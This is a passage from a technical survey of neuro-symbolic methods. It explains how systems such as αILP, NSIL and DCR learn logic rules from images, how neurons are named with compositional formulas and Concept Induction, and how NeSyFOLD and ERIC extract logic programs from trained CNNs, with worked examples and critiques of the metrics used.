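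The main test of αILP used Kandinsky patterns, drawings of flat coloured shapes that follow a hidden rule. In one of the four patterns, a red triangle must be close to an object of a different colour and shape. αILP classified all the test images correctly for all four patterns, even when the training set shrank from 20,000 images to 2,000. An ordinary image network did poorly on every pattern.

The comparison gives αILP an advantage, though, because its detector had already been trained on 15,000 drawings with labelled objects, and its `closeby` predicate on 10,000 drawings made to show that relation. One of the four patterns is "two objects are close to each other", so αILP had learned most of that concept before the search for rules began. A fairer baseline, a small neural network given the same detector's output, exceeded 90 percent on one pattern but did worse on the other three, which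 suggests that the rules themselves help.

αILP also scored above 97 percent on CLEVR-Hans3, where the training images contain a misleading regularity. One class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training images the large cube is always gray. In the test images it can have any colour. Shindo and colleagues describe their system as robust to such regularities. But the images used to choose the rules contain the same regularity, so a rule that includes "gray" would fit them just as well. What protects αILP is a limit on how many conditions the search may add. That works when the intended rule is the shorter one, and would fail if the misleading rule were shorter.

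The search is also slow, at about 1 to 17 minutes per task, because it runs the reasoning for each candidate. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor, NEUMANN, that avoids this. It gives all the candidate clauses equal weights and scores each one by how much the error would fall if its weight rose a little, so one pass through the images scores them all. For a "red cube" task, the candidates might include clauses for red, blue and yellow objects, and the red one would score highest. NEUMANN also stores the links between facts and groundings as a graph instead of a full table. With 1,000 facts and 10,000 groundings, the table needs at least 10 million entries, while the graph has 11,000 nodes and a few connections for each grounding.

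### Searching for rules while the network trains

αILP needs a detector that already knows what a circle is. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, removed this requirement. Their system, NSIL, starts with an untrained network and no rules, and it sees only the final label of each example.

In one task, each example is a pair of handwritten digits. The label is the value of the second digit if the first is even, and that value plus nine if the first is odd. NSIL begins with any program that can produce all the labels. It trains the network with this program for one pass through the data, using NeurASP to work out which digits would explain each label. It then searches for a better program and repeats the two steps.

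The new program H comes from an ordinary symbolic search, with no gradients, for the lowest value of

    score(H) = |H| + sum of the penalties for the examples H gets wrong

where |H| is the length of the program. The examples here are statements such as "the digits 1 and 2 should give the label 3" or "the digits 0 and 4 should not give 3". Their penalties, from 0 to 100, depend on how the whole system is currently doing. Cunnington and colleagues illustrate this with plain addition. Suppose that the current, wrong program assigns the label 3 to the pairs (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and that the system misclassifies 95 percent of the images labelled 3. NSIL divides the 95 among the three pairs, which puts a penalty of about 32 on keeping each of them. But for images labelled 3, the network predicts only (1, 2), with 75 percent confidence. NSIL therefore cancels the penalty on keeping that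 pair and adds one of 75 for dropping it. The next program then has a reason to retain 1 + 2 = 3 and abandon the other two.

For the even-and-odd task, NSIL learned the correct rules. With simpler names, they read:

    label(A, B, N) :- even(A), N = B.
    label(A, B, N) :- not even(A), plus_nine(B, N).

NSIL predicted 98.2 percent of the labels correctly after training on 24,000 pairs, and 95.1 percent after training on 5 percent of them. NeurASP, which was given the correct rules from the start, reached 98.0 and 95.0 percent, so having to learn the rules did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task. It did on plain addition with 5 percent of the data, where NSIL reached 87.8 percent and NeurASP 91.5 percent. After training on all the pairs, NSIL's network also recognised single digits with 98.6 percent accuracy, so it had not learned a wrong reading of the digits (a reasoning shortcut).

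The rules look less impressive because the vocabulary already contained `even`, `not even` and `plus_nine`, so NSIL only had to arrange them correctly. To test this, Cunnington and colleagues added subtraction, multiplication, division and the relations `plus_one` to `plus_eight`. NSIL still found the right program, but it took 16 hours instead of 8 minutes.

In return, symbolic search can handle richer programs. αILP's clauses contain no `not`, while NSIL can learn exceptions, constraints and free choices. In another task, each example shows a few sets of digits, and the label is yes if some choice of at most two digits includes a member of every set, and no otherwise. For {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, the digits 1 and 4 suffice. NSIL learned a program that chooses digits freely and rejects any choice that misses a set. It answered 99.6 percent of the test questions correctly. Although the labels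 were only yes or no, the program can also list all the choices that work.

### A separate rule for each input

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, instead used a neural network to generate a new rule for every input. Their system, the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), uses only concepts that apply to the whole input, such as "soft", "round" and "yellow", and has no objects or variables. For each concept it receives a truth degree and an embedding, a long vector that carries more information than the degree.

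Two small networks read each embedding. One decides whether the concept is relevant to the class, and the other decides whether it should appear as it is or negated. For a particular banana, they might ignore "soft", negate "round" and keep "yellow", which gives the rule

    banana ⇔ not round and yellow

DCR then applies the rule to the truth degrees, without the embeddings. If "round" has a degree of 0.1 and "yellow" 0.8, Gödel logic gives "not round" a degree of 0.9 and takes the minimum of the two conditions, so the fruit is a banana to degree 0.8.

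Barbiero and colleagues tested DCR on adding two handwritten digits, without labels for the single digits. DCR scored 97.4 percent, while four systems that had been given the rules of addition scored between 97.2 and 98.0. To get a rule for a whole class, DCR joins the rules for individual inputs with "or". Its rule for the sum 17 is "a 9 and then an 8, or an 8 and then a 9". This is correct, but it is part of a list that covers only the 100 digit pairs. NSIL learned the single rule `N = A + B` for the same task, and that rule also applies to numbers above 9.

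DCR computes its answer by running the rule, so the rule accurately records the last step, but it doesn't explain why the network produced that rule. In principle, the network could be given a round green fruit and produce the rule "round and not yellow" for banana, and DCR would then classify the fruit as a banana. Something similar happened in a test where an input belongs to class 1 if three concepts are all present and to class 0 if all three are absent. For some class 0 inputs, the second and third concepts were wrongly predicted as present. DCR then produced a rule for class 1 that required the first concept to be absent and the other two to be present. The wrong predictions satisfied this rule, so DCR assigned the inputs to class 1. Barbiero and colleagues present such rules as explanations of mistakes, and the rules do show which concepts were used in the answer. But because the rule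 adapts to each input, seeing one rule gives a reader little basis for predicting the next. Barbiero and colleagues also acknowledge that the combined rules may not match the system's exact reasoning.

### Choosing among formulas

*Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) again uses one fixed rule for all inputs, but a person can choose how much of it to leave open. It adds a choice operator, written with square brackets, to ordinary Boolean formulas. For example, `[a, b] and [c, d] and not e` stands for four formulas, one for each way of picking one option from each bracket. Each option has a trainable weight, and a small adjustment ensures that exactly one weight in each bracket exceeds 0.5. If a rule r is doubtful, it can be written as `[r, true]`, and training determines whether to keep it.

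The system uses Gödel logic because it permits rounding without changing the answer. For example, the bracket `[a, b]` might have weights of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, with truth degrees of 0.7 for a and 0 for b. Rounding all these values first selects a, which is true. But product logic multiplies 0.6 by 0.7 to get 0.42, which rounds to false, so the rounded formula that a person reads would disagree with the trained system. Gödel logic takes the minimum of 0.6 and 0.7, which rounds to true. With Gödel logic, rounding before or after the calculation gives the same result for every formula, as long as no value is exactly 0.5.

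The guarantee covers how well the formula matches the system, not how accurate either is. On 12 tabular datasets, the method's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for unequal class sizes) was 0.85. A competing method based on product logic scored 0.87, but only 0.84 after its rules were extracted. An ordinary neural network scored 0.89.

The difference was much larger on tic-tac-toe boards made of handwritten digits and labeled only by whether X has won. The best version of the method scored 0.97 on the images, and its extracted formulas scored 0.99. A competing network of logic gates scored 0.96 before rounding and 0.37 after. In 4 of 30 runs, the method found the exact formula, with one clause for each of the eight winning lines.

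That formula at first referred to the image network's numbered output units, which the researchers named X, O and B only after training. In αILP, by contrast, "red" and "circle" have meanings before the search begins, because people labelled objects for the detector.

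## How are logical formulas attached to single neurons?

A person can name three output units in a few minutes by looking at the images that activate them. One layer of an ordinary image classifier can have 512 units, so researchers usually automate the naming. They compare the places in an image where a unit is active with the outlines of objects that people have drawn and labelled, and name the unit after the concept that matches best.

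### Matching a unit with one concept

Bau and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2017 as Network Dissection. A unit in a convolutional layer produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly the unit responds at each place in the image. Network Dissection stretches the grid to the size of the image and applies a threshold. Each unit has its own threshold, set so that only 0.5 percent of its activations over all the images exceed it. The result is a mask that is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere.

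The outlines supply masks of the same kind. The mask for "water", for example, is 1 at every pixel that shows water. Network Dissection then scores each concept C against the unit n by intersection over union (IoU):

    IoU(n, C) = |M_n ∩ C| / |M_n ∪ C|

M_n is the set of pixels, across all images, where the unit is active, and C is the set of pixels where the concept is present. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

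Suppose there are only five locations, and the unit is active at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Concept A is present at 1, 2, 3 and 5. The two sets share three locations and together cover five, so the IoU is 0.6. Concept B is present at 1 and 2, and concept C at 3 and 4, so each has an IoU of 2/4 = 0.5. Network Dissection therefore labels the unit with concept A.

Real scores are much lower. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes. They had masks for 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours, and a unit's best single concept had an IoU of 0.059 on average. This is partly because a unit's mask covers only 0.5 percent of all pixels, so a concept that covers 5 percent of them can't score above 0.1, even if it contains the unit's whole mask.

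### Formulas instead of single concepts

A single name can also be too simple. Network Dissection named unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas instead searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their formula for unit 106 lists bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, tennis courts and several other sports grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. It has an IoU of 0.17 and suggests that the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

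A formula's mask is computed pixel by pixel from the masks of its concepts, so IoU can score formulas in the same way as single concepts. Formulas are found with a beam search like the one in αILP. It starts with the 10 best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the 10 best results and repeats. Allowing up to 10 concepts per formula raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

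The rise alone is weak evidence that the formulas are better descriptions. A search that allows more concepts can still choose a shorter formula, so raising the limit almost never lowers the best score. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) warns that longer formulas can artificially inflate IoU. It also calculates that formulas of three concepts, with an average IoU of 0.08, covered 15 percent of the unit's mask on average, and that the unit was active on 18 percent of the area the formula picks out. Most of the unit's strongest activity therefore remains unexplained.

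The content of the formulas is more informative than the scores. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 31 percent of the units responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas whose concepts are clearly related, such as kinds of tower, and 10 had formulas that narrow a concept down, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The remaining 28 had formulas like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", whose concepts seem unrelated but all have vertical rails. The vocabulary had no word for vertical rails, so the search could only list things that have them.

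Mu and Andreas also tested whether a network is more accurate when its well-explained units are active, by measuring its accuracy on the inputs that activate each unit. In the scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU. The correlation was a modest 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units.

They found the opposite, a correlation of −0.60, in a network for entailment, which reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were simple facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurs in the first sentence or how many words the sentences share. Entailment takes more than spotting words, so if a short formula over words describes a unit well, the unit has probably learned a shortcut. For example, one unit is active mainly when "man" occurs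 in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushes the network towards "contradiction". A high IoU therefore shows that a unit is easy to describe in the given vocabulary, which may be a good or bad sign about the network.

A formula can have a high IoU even when the unit's role is unclear. Another unit in the entailment network has an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Nearly every pair of sentences satisfies this formula, and the score is high because the unit is active for more than half of all pairs. Mu and Andreas describe the unit's role as unclear.

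### When beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards most candidates early. In the example with five locations, a beam of width one keeps only A, which has the highest score of the three concepts. It then tries every way of adding a second concept to A. The best result is "A OR C", which covers all five locations and scores 4/5 = 0.8. But "B OR C" covers exactly the four locations where the unit is active, and scores 1.0. The search never tries this formula because it discarded both B and C in the first round.

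Adding a third concept doesn't fix the error in "A OR C", which is at location 5, where only A is present. "AND B" removes location 5 but also removes 3 and 4, while "AND NOT B" removes 1 and 2 and keeps 5. A beam of width two would have kept B or C alongside A and found the perfect formula, but with a thousand concepts, no practical width rules out such errors.

Checking every formula isn't practical either, because 1,198 concepts and the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2026, first released in November 2025), La Rosa and Gilpin rule out most of these formulas without computing their masks.

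Their method first divides the locations by how many concepts each one has. A unique location has exactly one concept and a common location has several. For a formula, let I_u and I_c be the numbers of unique and common locations where the formula is true and the unit is active. Let E_u and E_c be the corresponding numbers where the formula is true but the unit is inactive. Then

    IoU = (I_u + I_c) / (|M_n| + E_u + E_c)

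This is the same score as before, split into parts. In the example, locations 1 and 2 have both A and B, and location 3 has both A and C, so these three are common. Location 4 has only C and location 5 has only A, so these two are unique.

| Concept | I_u | I_c | E_u | E_c | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

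Two concepts never share a unique location, so the unique counts for "B OR C" add up to 0 + 1 = 1. Common locations can overlap, so their counts give only a range. Where the unit is active, B is present at two common locations and C at one, so together they cover two or three. The IoU of "B OR C" is therefore between 3/4 and 4/4. The method also stores which pairs of concepts never overlap. B and C are such a pair, so they cover three common locations and the IoU is exactly 1.0.

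The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the score a formula can reach when it is extended. Adding one more concept to A can't raise its score above 0.8, because OR can't remove location 5 and AND can't add location 4. For B, the upper limit is 1.0. The search always extends the formula with the highest upper limit, so it extends B before A. It drops a formula once its upper limit falls below a score that some other formula is certain to reach. Because the upper limit is never too low, the search can't drop the best formula.

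The guarantee assumes that a formula uses each concept only once, grows by one concept at a time, and has connectives that never return true when both inputs are false. The search therefore excludes formulas like "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", which join two pairs of concepts. A formula is also optimal only for the set of images, masks and thresholds used to find it.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal formulas with those found by a beam search of width five. Each formula used up to three concepts from a collection in which masks often overlap. Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 percent of the units in a ResNet, 23 percent in an AlexNet and 39 percent in a DenseNet (three common designs of image network). The optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search. A beam search that used the new estimates took two minutes.

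Where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Many of these DenseNet units are close to 0.04, the level below which researchers usually call a unit uninterpretable. Gains this small might well reverse on another set of images.

But the formulas often differ in meaning. In one case, "(table OR sink) AND white" became "(white AND table) OR sink", which no longer requires the sink to be white. In another, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". A reader would conclude that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the images contain no such ball pits. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms. Both formulas have the same IoU, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer the second.

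### Formulas for weaker activations

The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm and searched for a separate formula in each range. They also estimated scores from the sizes and bounding boxes of the masks, which cut the search time from over an hour per unit to under two minutes.

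The lowest range had the highest scores and the least informative formulas:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default formula is something like "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind in every range. Their scores are still high because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas. An IoU of 0.27 in the lowest range is therefore not evidence that the unit detects anything, but 0.09 in the highest range may be.

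Many units became more specific as their activation rose through the ranges above. One responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings. But another had formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that only about 15 percent had related formulas in all five ranges, though they note that such judgements are subjective. A name that fits a unit's strongest activations may therefore be wrong for its weaker ones.

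### Masks from a segmentation model

Few image collections come with outlines of every object, and those that do may outline objects irrelevant to the network being studied. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, examined a network that classifies bird species. When they tested it on ordinary scenes with human-drawn outlines, some of its units matched "pool table" and "car", with IoUs of 0.328 and 0.22, although classifying birds did not require recognising either.

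In their alternative, the user first writes a list of concepts, perhaps in separate groups for species, colours and body parts. A segmentation model then produces the masks by assigning each pixel of an image to one of the words it receives, and the usual search for formulas follows. If a concept seems to be missing, the user can add it and run the search again. For example, one unit of a scene classifier had a formula about brand names, and its IoU rose after the researchers added words for shops and shop windows.

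On scenes where human outlines exist, the model's masks gave similar scores, such as 0.079 against 0.070 in the highest activation range. But the two kinds of masks led to the same concepts only 56 percent of the time in that range, compared with 91 percent in the second-lowest range. Some differences are harmless, as when one method gives "CD player" and the other "video player". Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. IoU can't reveal such errors, because it measures only how well the unit matches the masks, not whether the masks are right.

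La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the new formulas scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, and those based on ordinary scenes scored 1.51. Formulas from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary scored 2.59 for relevance, but they scored highest on whether the concepts appear in the images, at 3.83 compared with 3.32 for the new formulas. Their vocabulary included "bird", which is accurate for bird photographs but gives little information about what a unit distinguishes.

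### Concept Induction

The methods above compare outlines in an image with a map of where a unit is active. A dense layer combines information from the whole image, so each of its units gives one number per image and has no such map. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) describes these units with a method originally developed for the Semantic Web, the effort to publish data with meanings that machines can process.

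Concept Induction has the same task as inductive logic programming, but its output is an expression in description logic, a family of logics for defining classes of things. For example, `mountain ⊓ bushes` combines two classes with "and". If no expression perfectly separates the positive examples from the negative ones, the system returns the best approximations.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied this to a dense layer of 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum, and the negative examples were images that activated it to at most 20 percent. The background knowledge linked the objects in each image to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. Such a hierarchy lets the system generalise.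 In an example from *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, a neuron responds to cars, trucks and motorcycles but not to bicycles or pedestrians, and the system can return "motor vehicle" instead of listing all three.

The system ranks expressions by coverage, the share of all examples that an expression puts on the right side:

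    coverage(E) = (positives that satisfy E + negatives that do not) / (all examples)

This score is too high when the negative examples far outnumber the positive ones. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that no image satisfies has a coverage of 0.99. In the 2024 study, every label scored above 0.96, so coverage was of little use for telling good labels from bad ones.

### Testing the labels on new images

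Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on images from a web search. For neuron 1, labeled "crosswalk", they retrieved 233 images with that search term and used 186 in the first test. The neuron was active for 165 of these, or 89 percent, but for only 29 percent of the images retrieved for other labels. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its own images activated the neuron. For each confirmed label, they then used the remaining images to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to that label's images than to images for other labels. Neuron 1's average activation was 4.17 for crosswalk images and 0.67 for images for other labels.

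Of the 64 neurons, 20 had a confirmed label, and 19 of those labels passed the second test. No image had activated 14 of the other neurons. The label that failed the second test was "building": 89 percent of its own images activated the neuron in the first test, but so did 72 percent of the other images. One label that the first test rejected, "paper towels and jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated its neuron.

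Testing a label on new images is better than scoring it only on the images that produced it, but the tests are easy to pass for two reasons. The first test doesn't measure how often other images activate the neuron. "Central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, passed both tests even though 85 percent of the other images also activated its neuron. Also, the paper's tables define "active" as at least 80 percent of the neuron's maximum, but their numbers fit only a threshold near zero. For example, more than half of the other images count as activating the neuron for "night table", but their median activation is 0.35, compared with 2.50 for night tables.

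The tests also can't tell which of two related labels is right. Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and asked it for labels. For neuron 1 it proposed "street scene", which activated the neuron for 92 percent of its own images and 30 percent of the others. By this standard it is as good a label as "crosswalk". GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, more than the 20 from Concept Induction, and 25 of them passed the second test. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless prefer Concept Induction, because it gave 19 different labels that passed both tests and GPT-4 gave 12, and because a person can follow how the system reached each label. (Whether people find the labels helpful is a question for user studies.)

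In their tutorial, Dalal and colleagues applied the same procedure to another scene collection and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which passed the second test. Six of the confirmed neurons had the label "snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scene classes the network had learned to recognize, so these neurons may simply respond to whatever distinguishes that class.

Object names suit neurons in late layers, but neurons in earlier layers tend to respond to edges and textures. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) therefore used measurements instead of objects. An expression might require, for example, that a certain texture measure lie between 0.105 and 0.150. They cut small patches, mostly of background, from photographs of crops, weeds and flowers, and searched for expressions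 that described neurons at three depths in four networks. They accepted an expression if, on images not used in the search, patches that satisfied it activated the neuron significantly more than other patches did and the difference was at least medium-sized.

Of the 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a type of measurement that the study could test, 27 percent passed. It had started with 105,000 pairings, but many yielded no usable expression, so about 13 percent of the total passed. The pass rate averaged 40 percent in the middle layers and 12 percent in the deepest ones. Expressions about edges had the highest rate, at 65 percent. These measurements therefore describe the middle of a network better than its end, where the earlier studies used objects. Like IoU, the test measures only how activations vary with the images, so it can't show whether a network relies on a neuron for its answer.

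## How is a logic program extracted from a network that is already trained?

A formula for one neuron describes when that neuron is active, but a classifier bases its answer on hundreds of neurons. Rule extraction therefore converts each unit's output to true or false and searches for rules that predict the class from these values. NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar and colleagues, does this for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a common image network. The method discards some information at every step.

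### From activation maps to a table of bits

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 kernels, and each kernel produces a map of 14 by 14 numbers for an image. NeSyFOLD first reduces each map to a single number, its norm. For image i and kernel k,

    a(i, k) = √(sum of the squared entries in the map)

The kernel counts as active if this norm exceeds a threshold, which depends on the kernel's norms over all the training images:

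    θ(k) = α · mean(k) + γ · sd(k)

Here sd is the standard deviation, and Padalkar and colleagues set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.7. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per kernel, where 1 means the kernel is active and 0 means it is inactive.

Taking the norm of each map and then applying a threshold reduces about 100,000 numbers per image to 512 bits. The norm doesn't record where in the map a response occurs. A map with a single response of 5 has the same norm as a map with responses of 3 and 4 in opposite corners, so no rule can express that a pillow lies on a bed. The threshold then discards the strength of the response, because a norm just above it and a norm five times as high both become 1.

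### Learning rules with exceptions

A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M turns the table into a logic program. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers many images of the class and few others. Then it swaps the two groups and runs again on them to look for exceptions to the rule.

Suppose there are 40 bedrooms and 60 other rooms, and the bed kernel is active for 38 of the bedrooms and 6 of the other rooms. The user limits the ratio of wrong to right images that the default part of a rule may cover. If the limit is 0.2, `bed(X)` is good enough, since 6/38 is about 0.16. To find exceptions, FOLD-SE-M then treats the 6 wrongly covered rooms as positive examples and the 38 bedrooms as negative ones. If the sink kernel is active for 5 of the 6 rooms and 2 of the bedrooms, and the pillow kernel is active for those 2 bedrooms but none of the 5 rooms, the exception becomes "sink and not pillow".

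One room is still misclassified. FOLD-SE-M could write another exception for it, but the user also sets the minimum number of training images that a rule must cover. These two limits keep the program short by leaving some images misclassified, so the rules can lose accuracy even if the bits contain enough information to classify every image correctly.

### Running a program on one image

The following program is invented, but it has the form of the programs that NeSyFOLD extracts:

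    target(X, 'bathroom') :- bathtub(X), not bed(X).
    target(X, 'bedroom')  :- bed(X), not ab1(X).
    target(X, 'kitchen')  :- cabinet(X).
    ab1(X) :- sink(X), not pillow(X).

FOLD-SE-M numbers its exceptions ab1, ab2 and so on, short for "abnormal". Take a photograph of a kitchen with a long cushioned bench, which the bed kernel responds to. With invented norms, the bits come out as follows:

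| Kernel | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Norm for this image | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | 10 | 6 | 10.2 | 3 | 0 |
| bed | 12 | 8 | 12.8 | 14 | 1 |
| sink | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 1 |
| pillow | 8 | 6 | 9.0 | 2 | 0 |
| cabinet | 15 | 5 | 12.5 | 21 | 1 |

The interpreter tries the rules from the top and stops at the first one that succeeds. The bathroom rule fails because `bathtub` is false. For the bedroom rule, `bed` is true, but so is `ab1`, because the sink kernel is active and the pillow kernel is not. The bedroom rule therefore fails too. The kitchen rule needs only `cabinet`, which is true, so the answer is "kitchen". A separate interpreter, s(CASP), can print the rule that succeeded and the facts behind it.

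The program tries the rules in a fixed order, so a reader can't interpret the kitchen rule on its own. The program classifies a room with a cabinet as a kitchen only if the bathroom and bedroom rules have already failed.

The program's output also depends on the thresholds. The sink kernel's norm of 9.5 is below its mean of 10 but above its threshold. *ERIC*, an earlier system for extracting rules (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), sets each threshold at the mean. With that choice, the sink bit would be 0, `ab1` would fail, and the program would classify the kitchen as a bedroom.

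### Naming the kernels

To name the numbered kernels in the rules, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images with the highest norms for a kernel and compares the kernel's active region in each with human-drawn outlines of objects. Padalkar and colleagues call their score IoU, but it divides the overlap by the active region alone:

    score(c) = (pixels of concept c in the active region) / (pixels in the active region)

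This favours large objects. Suppose the active region has 100 pixels, of which 60 show a wall and 40 show a bathtub. The score is 0.6 for "wall" and 0.4 for "bathtub". If the wall covers 3,000 pixels in all and the bathtub covers 50, the true IoU is 0.02 for the wall and 0.36 for the bathtub. The usual measure would therefore choose the bathtub.

NeSyFOLD adds the scores over the ten images, rescales them, and keeps every concept whose score is within a chosen margin of the highest. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for a door and 0.1 for a drawer, a margin of 0.1 gives the kernel the name `cabinets1_door1`. The numbers in the name distinguish kernels that share a concept.

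Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as right if at least one of its concepts was visible in the active region. Wider margins gave better results, but this is unsurprising, since a longer name has more chances to be right and tells the reader less. Names like `cabinets1_door1` also leave out how the kernel responds to each of the two concepts. (*Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping*, a later variant, first groups kernels whose maps are similar, so that a group of kernels takes the place of a single one.)

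### Accuracy, fidelity and size

The table gives results for scene photographs and traffic signs, averaged over five runs. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages, and size is the total number of conditions in the rules. The last column covers networks that Padalkar and colleagues trained further with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class rely on a few kernels. It rewards the kernels most likely to be active for a class and penalises the rest.

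| Classes | Original network: accuracy | Rules: accuracy / fidelity / size | Rules after sparse training: accuracy / fidelity / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97 | 92 / 93 / 28 | 92 / 93 / 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94 | 84 / 85 / 49 | 86 / 87 / 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 92 / 94 / 26 | 91 / 92 / 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 79 / 83 / 60 | 78 / 82 / 23 |
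| Five kinds of room | 85 | 64 / 67 / 131 | 67 / 70 / 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 42 / 46 / 131 | 44 / 49 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 / 75 / 418 | 85 / 85 / 99 |

With two classes, the rules are a fair summary of the network. With five kinds of room, they give a different answer from the network on a third of the images, and with ten, on more than half. For the ten-room set, the learner used only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident, because the network had learned the classes poorly.

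Sparse training cut the rule sets from 120 conditions to 36 on average. Accuracy and fidelity both fell by one or two points on the road scenes and rose by two or three on the larger sets of rooms. The ten-point gain on traffic signs is uncertain, since the five runs had a standard deviation of 13 points. Sparse training also changes the weights, so the smaller program describes a different network, which doesn't help someone who needs to understand one already in use.

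Padalkar and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy with more classes to the thresholds. When a kernel has to help with several classes, how strongly it responds matters more, and one bit can't record that. This is plausible, but their results don't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the rule learner. Training an unrestricted classifier on the same bits would separate them, because any accuracy it recovered must have been lost in learning the rules. A later method, which trains kernels to give nearly binary outputs so that thresholding changes less, provides some indirect support. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method raised accuracy by 9 percent over earlier methods, cut the size of rule sets by 53 percent and left an accuracy gap of 3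 percent to the original networks.

*Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) does without a threshold for each unit. It puts a decision tree on top of convolutional layers and lets each branch test a weighted sum of a few features. The tree can therefore still take into account how strongly a unit activates, but a condition like "0.7 times one feature plus 0.4 times another exceeds 2" is harder to name than `bed(X)`.

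### ERIC and the cost of chaining layers

NeSyFOLD takes everything up to the last convolutional layer as given. ERIC can also extract rules for earlier layers, with one set per layer. It turns each kernel's feature map into a bit by comparing the map's norm (the sum of absolute values) with the kernel's mean norm. A decision tree then predicts each kernel's bit from the previous layer's bits, and every path that ends in "active" becomes a rule. The network supplies the bits for the first layer in the chain, and the rules produce all later bits.

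For a single layer, Townsend and colleagues tested VGG16 on all ten three-class combinations of five kinds of road scene. The best settings gave 25 to 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total. On test images, the accuracy loss ranged from 0.1 points for desert roads, forest roads and highways to 21.3 points for driveways, forest roads and streets.

These rules show some of what separates the classes. With names that the researchers chose by looking at the ten images that activated each kernel most, one rule reads:

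    not tree_trunk and not tree_tops and not trees_misc and grass → desert road

The program's rule identified desert roads by grass without trees. This would be a poor general definition, but it was enough here because the only other classes were forest roads and streets. Both the network and the program mislabelled one forest road with few trees as a desert road, and this rule accounts for the program's error.

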